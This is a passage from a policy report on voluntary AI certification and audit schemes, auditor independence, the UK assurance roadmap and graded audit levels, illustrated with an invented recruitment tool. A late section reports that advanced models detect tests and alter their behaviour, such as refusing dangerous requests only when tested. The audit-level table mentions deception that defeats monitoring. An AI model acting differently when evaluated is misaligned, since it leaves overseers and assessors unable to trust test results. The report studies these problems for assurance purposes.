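*Assessing the State of AI Policy* (DeFranco and Biersmith, 2024) cites earlier research that sorted AI certification into four types: companies certifying their own systems, and third parties certifying systems, individuals or organisations. ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations. The engineers' association IEEE runs IEEE CertifAIEd, and the Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation in Geneva, developed the Digital Trust Label. Both schemes offer third-party assessment of a particular product or service.

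| Scheme | Object of the assessment | Assessor | What a buyer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI, within a stated scope | A certification body | The organisation has a working process for managing AI |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | An AI product's transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy | An assessor authorised by IEEE, whose findings a certifier reviews | The product met IEEE's criteria when the assessor examined it |
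| Digital Trust Label | A digital service's security, data protection, reliability and fair interaction with users | An outside auditor | The service met the label's 35 criteria |

A general policy on bias would be less likely to satisfy a CertifAIEd assessor, who would want evidence about the CV-ranking company's software itself. Much of that evidence would still be documents, and a buyer would not learn the selection ratio from the mark. IEEE also certifies individual professionals under the CertifAIEd name, so a consultant's credential is not evidence about any product.

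The Digital Trust Label is meant for consumers, and a website or app can earn it whether or not it uses AI. Its criteria on fair interaction include telling people about automated decisions. On an employer's recruitment site, the label could reassure applicants that they would know when an algorithm was assessing them, but it would not show that the algorithm treated them fairly.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares ten AI governance instruments, including these three and the NIST framework. It rates both product schemes "strong" on measurement and assurance but only "partial" on impact. It rates ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" on assurance and "none" on impact. Only the Digital Trust Label received a "strong" rating as a market signal.

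The scores are rough. The comparison relied on desk research, and the published table has seven columns although the text describes eight dimensions. The paper also argues for a new kind of certification, so low scores for the existing kinds help its case. The score of "none" for ISO/IEC 42001 as a market signal is particularly hard to accept, since Workday publicly announced its certificate and customers evidently receive a signal from it, though perhaps an inaccurate one.

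### Process or outcome

The main argument for certifying a process is that AI systems change. If the CV-ranking company retrains its model every month, a product test in January covers one of that year's 12 versions. A process auditor can check whether the company tests every version before release. A company with 30 AI products can also run them under one management system instead of paying for 30 separate assessments. Because auditors return each year, they can compare what the company promised with what it did. They can also ask who has authority to stop a release and what happened to last year's complaints, which a test of the software would not reveal.

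Product tests have their own weaknesses. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that advanced models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. This matters more for a general-purpose AI agent than for a simple CV-ranking model, but recruitment companies may build their products on general-purpose models.

The objection is that a sound process can produce a harmful system. The invented company could pass every audit while its software selected 300 people from one group for every 500 from another. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare AI to cars, which buyers trust both because they have passed safety tests and because their manufacturers follow good practices. They also fear that companies treat the minimum standard as the goal.

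They also want certifiers to look for evidence that a system does good. Under their proposal, an entry-level certificate would draw on evidence that many responsible companies already have, and each higher level would require stronger proof of benefits in real use. A similar system of levels has worked for LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings.

Benefit is hard to use as a test for recruitment software. An employer may value the hours it saves, while applicants care about whether it overlooks qualified people. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want affected communities to help define benefit, but employers and applicants could easily disagree. The researchers also argue that the measurements are feasible because leading AI developers already keep test results, monitoring logs and incident records. A small recruitment software company may have far less. Measuring unequal selection rates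 is easier and would be enough to expose the problem in the example.

Much of the disagreement is about whether better processes usually lead to better systems, and there is little evidence on this. When NIST published its framework in 2023, it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work and described the benefits only as ones users could expect.

An employer could demand a supplier's fairness target and latest results along with its certificate, because ISO/IEC 42001 already requires companies to set objectives and monitor their progress. SOC 2, a voluntary auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data, is a precedent. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, it became effectively mandatory because large customers required it from their suppliers. But buyers need more skill to interpret a selection ratio than to recognise a certification mark. Papakonstantinou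 and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

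## Which requirements voluntary schemes keep and which they lose

ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework, AI Verify and HUDERIA all address human oversight, but none requires a person to decide each case. A retailer could follow all four and still let software make the final decision on every job application. Most other requirements in the OECD Principles and the Universal Guidelines are also weaker in these schemes, and a few are missing.

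### Twelve demands in four schemes

The matrix below uses three marks. "Kept" means the scheme requires much the same thing as the principle. "Weakened" means it covers the subject but requires less, such as recording a problem instead of solving it. "Absent" means it has no matching provision. Where the OECD Principles and the Universal Guidelines differ, the matrix compares schemes with the stricter wording. Neither text has a specific rule on remedy, so the remedy row uses the remedy step of the OECD's due diligence guidance.

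In the ISO/IEC 42001 column, numbers beginning with A refer to the controls in Annex A, and the others to the main clauses. HUDERIA has no numbered requirements, so its column names the relevant stage. COBRA is HUDERIA's opening risk analysis and includes scoping, triage and the "Zero questions".

| Demand | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | AI Verify | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a decision to the person concerned | Weakened: information for users (A.8.2) | Weakened: explain the model to guide its use and governance (Measure 2.9) | Weakened: give the factors, where possible (1.1.4) | Weakened: treat explainability as a risk factor (COBRA) |
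| Have a person make the final decision | Weakened: oversight is one possible aim of responsible use (A.9.3) | Weakened: define and document oversight (Map 3.5) | Weakened: log whether a person accepted the output (3.4.1) | Weakened: record the degree of human intervention (scoping) |
| Name the responsible institution publicly | Weakened: allocate responsibilities (A.10.2) | Weakened: document roles internally (Govern 2.1) | Weakened: publish general information on AI use (1.7.1) | Weakened: map roles (scoping) |
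| Ensure fairness | Weakened: assess effects on people and groups (A.5.4) | Weakened: evaluate and document bias (Measure 2.11) | Weakened: checks and a software test, no pass mark (principle 7) | Weakened: consider whether effects are equitable (Zero questions) |
| Evaluate purpose, benefits and risks before deployment | Kept (6.1.4, 8.4, A.6.2.5) | Kept (Map 1.1, 3.1 and 5.1; Manage 1.1) | Weakened: assess safety risks (4.1.1–4.3.1) | Kept (triage) |
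| Assure data quality and provenance | Kept (A.7.4, A.7.5) | Weakened: document data selection (Map 2.3) | Kept (principle 8, 3.2.1) | Weakened: consider whether data is good enough (Zero questions) |
| Secure the system | Weakened: treat the risks identified (6.1.3) | Weakened: evaluate and document (Measure 2.7) | Kept (5.1.1–5.7.1) | Weakened: consider misuse (Zero questions) |
| No secret profiling | Absent | Absent | Weakened: disclose AI and personal data use (1.1.2, 1.4.1) | Weakened: consider compatibility with human rights (triage) |
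| No general-purpose government score | Absent | Absent | Absent | Weakened: consider compatibility with human rights (triage) |
| Shut down a system people cannot control | Absent: A.6.2.6 covers operation and monitoring | Weakened: be able to deactivate it (Manage 2.4) | Weakened: human oversight (principle 10) | Weakened: repeat the assessment during use (iterative review) |
| Let affected people challenge an outcome | Weakened: a way to report adverse effects (A.8.3) | Kept: a way to appeal outcomes (Measure 3.3) | Weakened: a way to report adverse impacts (1.6.1) | Weakened: access to remedies "where appropriate" (mitigation plan) |
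| Remedy harm | Absent | Absent | Absent from the checks the OECD cites (1.4.1–1.5.1) | Weakened: access to remedies "where appropriate" (mitigation plan) |

Of the 48 marks, seven are "kept", 32 are "weakened" and nine are "absent". A company that combined the strongest provisions of all four schemes would keep four of the twelve demands: evaluation before deployment, data quality, security and a way to challenge outcomes.

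Another reader could justify different marks. Several would be higher if the OECD's wording were the only standard. For example, AI Verify calls for explanations "where possible", which is no looser than the OECD's "where feasible and useful". NIST's outcome on deactivating systems also closely resembles the clause the OECD added in 2024.

The marks describe the text of each scheme, but users don't have to apply all of it. A company can exclude ISO/IEC 42001 controls if it justifies doing so, choose among NIST's outcomes, or use only parts of HUDERIA. In the *AI Verify Testing Framework*, a company answers each process check with "yes", "no" or "N/A". It could answer "no" to every fairness check and still complete the checklist, though readers of its report would see the answers.

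HUDERIA has no "absent" marks because some of its questions are broad enough to cover almost any use of AI. A government planning to score its citizens, for example, would have to consider whether the score was compatible with human rights. But the government's own project team would answer that question, and the Council of Europe lets the authorities or the team choose the method of assessment.

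### How a demand loses force

Explanations often go to someone other than the rejected applicant. NIST's outcome covers explaining a model so that people can use and govern it responsibly. ISO/IEC 42001 requires information for users, who in recruitment are the employers. AI Verify's check 1.1.4 comes closest to the Universal Guidelines, because it covers telling the people affected which factors led to a decision and whether software made it. Its sample evidence is a shop's message: "You are being shown this product because you bought this item." A recruiter's version might be "We rejected your application because you have no driving licence".

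However, AI Verify's check 2.2.1 allows a company to choose a model that is harder to explain, provided it documents its reasons, the risks and the trade-offs. A company could therefore meet the check through documentation and still be unable to explain its decisions.

Even less remains of the right to a final human decision. AI Verify's check 3.4.1 covers logging a system's inputs and outputs, including whether a person accepted or rejected its recommendations, "especially when human-in-the-loop is required", but it doesn't specify when that is. If software rejects 500 applicants and no recruiter looks at them, an accurate log showing that no person was involved still gives the company the record the check calls for.

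Voluntary schemes keep more of the data quality requirement. ISO/IEC 42001 has separate controls for data quality and provenance, both of which The Public Voice demands, and an auditor can ask to see the records for each. But the organisation defines the quality its data must reach. A recruitment software company could decide that CVs from one country are good enough to train a tool it sells in ten countries.

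### What the OECD's comparison tables show

The OECD's due diligence guidance provides a separate check on the matrix. For each of its six steps, a table lists related provisions in other laws, standards and voluntary frameworks. The number of frameworks listed falls sharply at the last step.

| Step in the OECD's guidance | Frameworks listed | Which of the four schemes appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policies and management | 18 | All four |
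| 2. Identifying and assessing harm | 18 | All four |
| 3. Stopping, preventing and mitigating harm | 17 | All four |
| 4. Tracking results | 15 | All four |
| 5. Communicating publicly | 17 | All four |
| 6. Remedy | 7 | AI Verify only |

One of the 15 rows on tracking has no name, but its position and reference suggest that it is the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Two of the seven entries on remedy are binding EU laws, one on digital services and one on corporate due diligence. The other five are AI Verify, the UN's principles on business and human rights, and guidance from Australia, the UK and the ASEAN group of south-east Asian countries.

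A framework missing from a table may still cover the topic. The table on remedy omits HUDERIA, but the OECD itself lists HUDERIA's "Access to Remedies" under the third step. The table also omits NIST, although its framework calls for a way to appeal a system's outcomes. Such an appeal could lead an employer to reconsider a rejected applicant.

An entry also doesn't prove that a framework provides a remedy. For AI Verify, the OECD cites checks 1.4.1 to 1.5.1, which in the current framework cover publishing a privacy policy and telling users about incidents. The next check, 1.6.1, is more relevant because it covers a way for people outside the company to report harm. The OECD may have used an edition with different numbering, since AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which matches the framework to ISO/IEC 42001, refers to a section 12, and the current framework lists only 11 principles.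 The entry for the EU's Digital Services Act is also odd because it cites the article on terms and conditions but omits those on complaints and out-of-court settlement.

These errors partly cancel out, since removing AI Verify and adding HUDERIA leaves the total at seven. Counting every scheme with a complaints channel would raise it to at least ten, because AI Verify, NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 all have one. But a complaints channel does not oblige a company to reconsider an application or pay for lost earnings, so remedy remains the least developed step.

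The OECD warns that the tables are "not an equivalency framework", because the scope and nature of the provisions vary. A row may refer to a binding article or a paragraph of advice, and each counts once. The totals are therefore better evidence of which subjects the frameworks cover than of how well they cover them.

*Toward Empowering AI Governance with Redress Mechanisms* reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, that AI governance focuses on preventing harm and does too little for people whom a system has already harmed. Companies can easily confuse prevention with remedy in their risk plans. If an employer discovers in June that its software has been marking down applicants with career gaps since January, correcting the software protects future applicants but provides no remedy for those already rejected.

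### Ten instruments and no proof of benefit

The Universal Guidelines call for an evaluation of a system's benefits as well as its risks. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared how ten instruments of different kinds treat benefits, and the Digital Trust Council published the comparison in July 2026. Two of the instruments, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, are also in the matrix. The others include the EU's AI Act, UNESCO's recommendation, Canada's algorithmic impact assessment, a safety benchmark from Stanford University and companies' own toolkits.

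Each instrument received a rating of "strong", "partial" or "none" on every dimension in the published table.

| Dimension | Strong | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Measurement | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Assurance | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Lifecycle | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Market signal | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Credibility | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Legitimacy | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The main finding is that none of the ten requires evidence that an AI system benefits the communities it serves. A company could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act's high-risk rules with recruitment software that picks no better candidates than the method it replaced. Applicants would bear the risk of errors, and nobody would have to show that the software benefited them or the employer.

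The ratings deserve less confidence than the finding that no instrument requires such evidence. The table omits one of the eight dimensions, and readers cannot tell which one or whether it would change the results. The reasons for each rating are in a separate annex. The researchers also have an interest in promoting certification, and one of them works for the Digital Trust Council. The finding does not depend on the ratings, and a single clause requiring such evidence in any of the ten instruments would refute it.

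The matrix supports a qualified version of the claim. NIST's framework includes examining a system's potential benefits, and HUDERIA, which is not among the ten, has users weigh benefits against risks before they build or deploy a system. Both cover benefits that an organisation expects, and neither requires it to prove a year later that those benefits occurred.

### Why some demands survive

Auditors can most easily check things that an organisation does repeatedly and records. They can check data provenance by looking at whether a company has records of where its training data came from, and security by looking at the results of tests that staff have run and filed. The right to a human decision is harder to check because it belongs to each applicant separately, and a policy document is not proof that 20,000 people each received a human decision.

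NIST's *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation* notes that logical constraints may prevent some testing methods from addressing certain criteria at all. For example, a software test can calculate selection rates, but rerunning the model cannot show whether a recruiter read an application.

When a scheme becomes involved also matters. Papademas and colleagues separately examined the 24 trust and quality marks in the OECD's tool catalogue. The marks most often covered validating or monitoring a system, and much less often its planning or data collection. Many seem designed for systems that already exist, but a retailer that abandons its recruitment software after a bad assessment has no product to put a mark on.

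The marks are also aimed mainly at data scientists, developers and business leaders, who have more use for a process than for a right that others could assert against them. Papademas and colleagues conclude that organisations filter ethical commitments through "organizational feasibility, technical legibility, and institutional incentives". Their evidence covers only one catalogue, but their conclusion fits most of the matrix.

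The number of checks in AI Verify only partly fits the pattern that technical subjects survive best. The web edition, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, has 106 process checks, of which 41 concern safety, security or robustness and only one concerns explainability. But human agency and oversight has nine checks, more than fairness with six or data governance with four, even though it begins as an individual right.

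### Cases that do not fit

All four schemes weaken the demand for fairness, although it is among the easiest to measure. They keep the test, because a company can calculate a selection ratio in minutes, but they don't require the result that the principle calls for. A scheme that set a minimum ratio would have to choose between rival ideas of fairness and might fail a customer's product.

The ban on general-purpose government scores is another awkward case, because an auditor could check it more easily than fairness. In most countries, finding out whether the government keeps such a score would take little technical skill. The ban is probably missing from three of the schemes because a government that wants to score its citizens has no reason to seek a report under a scheme that forbids it. ISO/IEC 42001 is also written for organisations of every kind, and very few of its users are national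 governments.

Publicly naming the institution responsible for a system would be easier still, since one line on a website would do. All four schemes cover responsibility, but mostly by assigning roles within an organisation or among its business partners. The obstacle to public naming may be incentives. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its system's weaknesses helps regulators, competitors and people suing it find them, while a company that discloses little avoids this risk. They are discussing technical limitations, but a software supplier might have the same reason not to tell rejected applicants its name.

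Individual rights can sometimes fit voluntary schemes too. NIST's outcome on appeals and AI Verify's check on explanations both turn something owed to a person into a process that a company can document. An auditor could count the appeals, read a sample and see how many changed the decision. But an applicant still could not insist on an appeal, because neither scheme gives applicants a claim against the company.

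The requirement for a final human decision could be converted into a criterion in the same way. An invented example is: "Before each rejection, a recruiter opens the application and records a reason." An auditor could pick 50 of the 500 overnight rejections at random and check the log. If recruiters had skipped one rejection in ten, the sample would have less than a 1% chance of missing every case. The log could also show how long each application was open, which would expose a recruiter who approved all 500 in two minutes. This would not prove that the recruiter thought carefully, but auditors accept imperfect evidence on many other subjects. Leaving this requirement out of the schemes is therefore a choice that the limits of auditing do not fully explain.

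Schemes usually start from a system its owner has already decided to build, and HUDERIA is the clearest exception. Its triage stage includes an initial decision on whether to develop or deploy the system at all. If the team finds the use incompatible with human rights, the project ends there. The "Zero questions" help the team decide. A retailer, for example, would consider whether its existing way of sorting applications already works well enough, how much risk AI would add, whether the effects would be fair across groups, and whether it has the staff and money to deal with the risks.

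NIST's framework includes a similar decision in its Manage function, along with an outcome on considering non-AI alternatives. So a voluntary scheme can include the decision not to proceed. But neither NIST's framework nor HUDERIA leads to a certificate, and both leave the decision with the organisation that wants the system. HUDERIA's users may also skip its stakeholder process, in which case the people most likely to object might never hear of the project.

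The exceptions suggest that difficulty of auditing plays some part, but less than it first appears. Voluntary schemes tend to keep a requirement when an organisation can meet it through its own procedures and choose its own standard. They tend to weaken a requirement that demands a particular result or gives an outsider a claim, and to drop one that would forbid the whole project.

A defender of the schemes could reply that rights and prohibitions belong in law, and that a voluntary standard has no authority to create either. HUDERIA reflects this division, since the Council of Europe notes that national and international law determine which legal remedies are available. The EU's AI Act restores some of the requirements that the schemes lose, but only for the systems it covers. The reply is weaker for explanations and human review, because a company can offer both without any law, and a scheme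 could require both for certification.

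## Who does the checking, and how far the verdict can be trusted

A certification scheme could require a recruiter to open every application before rejecting it, but someone would still have to check the log. The employer or an outside auditor could do that. Similarly, the supplier, an employer considering buying the software, or an independent firm could test it for bias. Each of them can see different evidence and has different reasons to want a particular result.

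### What each assessor has and lacks

A supplier that tests its own software can examine the model, the training data and every customer complaint, but it also wants to sell the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting manufacturers certify too much of their own work.

An employer can test the software on its own vacancies, which the supplier may never have seen. But the employer usually cannot inspect the training data, and its interest in saving recruiters' time may conflict with applicants' interests.

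An independent assessor has no stake in the sale or in the hours saved, but sees only what the other two agree to show. "Independent" can also mean different things. Kim and colleagues count any assessor outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party. A company's own audit department could meet that definition, although ISO/IEC would class its work as first-party assessment.

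Whoever does the work needs four things:

- **Access** to the system and its records. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most outside assessors of advanced AI had only the access that ordinary users have.
- **Competence** in the subject as well as the technology. Someone who can calculate a selection ratio may not know what makes an applicant qualified for a nursing job.
- **Independence** from anyone who gains from a particular verdict.
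- **A published method**, so that readers know what the assessor tested and how. Developers' reports on new models sometimes omit the method, or even the assessor's name. The test questions themselves may have to stay secret, because a developer could otherwise train its system to pass.

### The UK's plan for a profession

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government set out to improve the supply of independent assessors. It counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, but independent assessors made up a relatively small part of it. The government identified four obstacles and paired each with an action.

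| Obstacle | Action |
|---|---|
| Buyers have no standard benchmark for judging an assurance service | Set up a consortium to work towards a recognised profession |
| Too few people have the necessary mix of skills | Write a skills and competencies framework |
| Assessors struggle to get information from the companies they assess | Map what information they need and how companies can share it |
| Assurance methods have to keep up with AI | Create an £11 million innovation fund |

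According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the government also considered three ways to guarantee quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting firms. It chose to begin with individuals and treated the other two as longer-term goals.

This order makes some sense, because an accreditation body needs a standard to judge firms against, and the government was trying to fix the lack of agreed standards. Wiggin (2025), another law firm, notes that accreditation or process certification would often be the remedy for unclear quality. Starting with people helps buyers more slowly, since a qualified auditor may still work for a firm with poor methods.

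Certifying individual auditors also deals mainly with competence. A certified auditor could still miss a bias if the client withheld data, such as the home addresses in the UK guidance's recruitment case. The roadmap's work on information sharing does not require clients to share it.

### Progress through a change of government

The consortium started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap appeared. BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs it, and the trade association techUK leads its industry advisory group. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics, develop a skills framework and map the information that assessors need. This work is meant to prepare for a certification scheme, probably starting with AI auditors.

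In July a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had written the roadmap. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced the transfer of AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, to the Cabinet Office, but did not mention assurance. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers admitted in September that a "small number of policy areas" still had no department. The ministers did not say whether assurance was one of them.

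techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a conference on 28 September, described the code, the skills framework and the information map as under way and the fund as about to open for applications. There was still no professional body to set standards for assessors. The programme also named DSIT as the consortium's supporter, although the government had abolished the department two months earlier.

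The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the UK's measurement standards, has opened a Centre for AI Measurement as part of the fund. In September, the centre asked for evidence to help it decide which testing problems to tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*).

The new government seems to have other priorities. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" developing advanced AI to assess its risks. But *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) discusses government testing of the most powerful models, cyber defence and ways to verify developers' claims, and doesn't mention the roadmap or the consortium. Most of that programme would not apply to a recruitment software company.

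### Access that depends on goodwill

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and does not need fees from the companies whose models it tests, so it is strong on competence and financial independence. But it has no legal power to demand access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, and by 12 October it was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

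A developer could release a model within seventeen days of finishing it. An assessor denied access for that long could still test the public version, but could not influence the decision to release it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help private assessors as well. It would set requirements for firms that assess AI in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure, and UKAS, the national accreditation body, would "certify" the firms that met them. ISO/IEC would call this accreditation, the option the roadmap postponed. UKAS already has a programme for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, but the new scheme would need its own criteria, and the government would have to widen the institute's remit.

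### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Auditors would verify each company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against regulations, good practice in the industry and its own policies. They would use confidential information and examine the company as a whole.

An auditor who examines only one system could assess it correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, a developer may have excellent safeguards on its public chatbot while its staff use a more powerful internal version with few restrictions. Someone could also steal the model behind a well-protected product from a poorly protected server and run it without the safeguards.

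The proposal grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence their verdicts deserve. The costs are the researchers' own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through the developer's interface, some internal documents, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
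| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some of the system's internal workings, safety and decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full, and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several parties |
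| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, tests of computer hardware, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had repeated the developer's tests and confirmed that the developer followed its release procedure. A higher level means more confidence in the finding, whether good or bad, so an auditor with full access might conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

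Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Even AAL-1 was rare. They count among the first examples a review by METR, an independent evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of its models committing sabotage. Three of the paper's contributors work at METR, and others belong to organisations that might carry out the audits it recommends, so many of them stand to benefit from demand for auditing.

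Developers are likely to object to access at these levels because their models and training data are valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods used in company takeovers, where a small team reads confidential files in a controlled environment and stays out of business decisions that the files could influence. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a developer could improve its report by hiding the worst evidence.

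The proposal does not cover companies that only build products on someone else's model. Such a company, for example a recruitment software supplier, would need a separate assessment. But Brundage and colleagues argue that the result of that assessment would be fully credible only if an auditor had also examined the underlying model.

### When the company pays its auditor

In most commercial audits, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers also generally depend on fees from the organisations they certify. An auditor that fails too many clients may lose business to more lenient rivals.

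Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier developers could easily be in that position because there are so few of these developers. A firm that did four AAL-1 audits a year at $450,000 each would get a quarter of its $1.8 million income from each client. It could depend less on each one by also auditing banks or hospitals, but it would then need people with different expertise.

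The proposed safeguards become stricter as the level of assurance rises. At AAL-1, auditors disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they also limit their dependence on any one client, publish their terms of engagement and observe a waiting period when staff move between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditors. Developers could, for instance, pay into a common fund that a public body uses to hire auditors, so that no developer could reward a favourable verdict with another contract.

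A different payer may bring its own bias. An insurer might press auditors to look hardest at harms that lead to claims, and a government might not welcome a damaging report on a company whose technology its army uses. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation for poor work. Public authorities would set and enforce the rules, but private firms would carry out the audits because few governments can recruit enough specialists or keep pace with the technology.

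A developer can also influence evaluators by controlling access to its models. Even an evaluator that takes no money from the developer may soften a report for fear of losing early access to the next model. Rules on payment would therefore have to come with a right of access, in a contract or in law, that the developer could not withdraw because of a bad verdict.

### A method tried on two systems

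Kim and colleagues have developed a more modest assurance process that could suit ordinary business software as well as public services. Their prototype has four parts:

1. A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage of a system's life, including managers, developers, users and the people it affects.
2. An interview protocol gives the assessor questions for each group, to find out whether people carried out those responsibilities.
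3. A maturity matrix describes good practice at every stage, against which the assessor grades both the process and its results.
4. A report template presents the findings and recommends improvements.

In the recruitment case, an assessor could ask managers why they wanted the software, developers how they tested it, recruiters how often they overruled it, and applicants what explanation they received. The assessor would then compare the answers with the data, the model and the test results. This would catch more than checking documents alone, since a recruiter might admit that nobody reads the applications the software rejects.

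The researchers tried the process on a tool that tags business documents for a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with practical experience of assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that different organisations can use the framework and that it can identify problems specific to a system.

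The trials cannot support much more than that. The team that designed the process also applied it, so its members knew what each question was for. Someone outside the team using the same templates might reach a different verdict. The six experts judged how useful the process seemed to them, which is weaker evidence than they could have given after using it on their own systems.

Two cases also cannot show that the process finds more problems than a careful review without it, or that systems improve afterwards. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this would take larger and longer studies. They also assume that good processes cause good outcomes, which they call a widely accepted premise, and do not test it. A sensible next trial would have two separate teams assess the same system, then return a year later to see which recommendations the organisation had followed and whether its results had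 improved.

### Tools for measuring, and little for what comes next

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 435 tools for AI audits and interviews with 35 practitioners about what they needed. Many of the tools help with setting standards and evaluating systems. The paper found much less support for the work before and after an evaluation, such as discovering harms and getting someone to act on the findings.

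An audit tool may calculate selection rates for men and women in seconds, but only if the auditor already suspects a difference. It may not reveal that applicants with career gaps do badly, and it cannot make the employer reconsider those applicants. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite the study to support a related complaint, that audit tools still tend to cover separate stages of a system's life rather than the whole.

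### Testing the model and using the system

Even an able, independent and well-equipped assessor can produce a misleading result by testing something other than what people use. Suppose a supplier's model scores job applicants. Scores in groups A and B follow bell curves of the same width, but B's average is lower by a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. The supplier's auditor tests the model with a pass mark that half of group A reaches. An employer with many applicants then raises the pass mark so that only a tenth of group A passes.

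| | Selected from 1,000 in group A | Selected from 1,000 in group B | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's test | 500 | 421 | 0.84 |
| Employer's use | 100 | 69 | 0.69 |

The auditor's result clears the four-fifths threshold and the employer's falls well short of it, although the model and its scores are the same. A small difference in average scores affects the ratio more when the pass mark is high and fewer people from either group reach it. The auditor made no mistake, but the employer cannot rely on a ratio of 0.84 without knowing the pass mark used to calculate it.

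Crick says a buyer has to know the conditions of a test, how uncertain its results are and how far they apply in the buyer's own setting. The same system can perform differently with different data, working practices or human oversight. The problem affects the most advanced systems too. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than 100 experts, which found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance.

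### Results with an expiry date

Even a test of the right system describes it only as it was when tested. A developer may change a model's instructions, filters or access to other software without changing the model itself, and any of these changes can alter how the system behaves. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, but they found that most outside assessments of advanced AI covered only a single point in time.

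They want auditors to list the conditions under which each verdict is valid, and the verdict to lapse when those conditions change. For the recruitment software, an auditor might write that the ratio of 0.84 applies only to the current version, with a pass mark that half of group A reaches, until the supplier retrains the model. The employer would then know that raising the pass mark had invalidated the result.

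Different kinds of evidence would need renewing at different intervals. An auditor could review a company's management once or twice a year and examine new releases and serious incidents as they happened, while software monitored the system's behaviour continuously. This would cost more than a yearly visit, and the company would have to tell the auditor about changes that might end a favourable verdict. At AAL-2, auditors would check for themselves that the model they tested is the one in use.

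### Models that recognise a test

Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that as advanced models get better at detecting tests and adjusting their behaviour, tests may underestimate risk in the systems that most need scrutiny. They do not measure how often this happens. They also report that METR no longer considers testing before release a sufficient safeguard by itself.

More testing of the same kind would not solve the problem. If a model refuses dangerous requests whenever it recognises a test, 10,000 recognisable tests will mislead assessors as much as 1,000, with a narrower margin of error. Assessors could make their tests more like ordinary use, or look for signs in the model's internal workings that it is holding back. The second approach needs access that most assessors lack, and Brundage and colleagues include it only from AAL-2 upwards.

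Evidence from actual use avoids part of the difficulty. An employer whose recruitment software runs on a general-purpose model could compare each demographic group's selection rate among real applicants with its rate in the supplier's tests. A large gap would not prove that the model had recognised the tests, since a different pass mark or mix of applicants could also explain it. But if the employer records applicants' groups and keeps the results, it would learn how the software treats the people who apply.

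## How the EU AI Act gives standards legal effect

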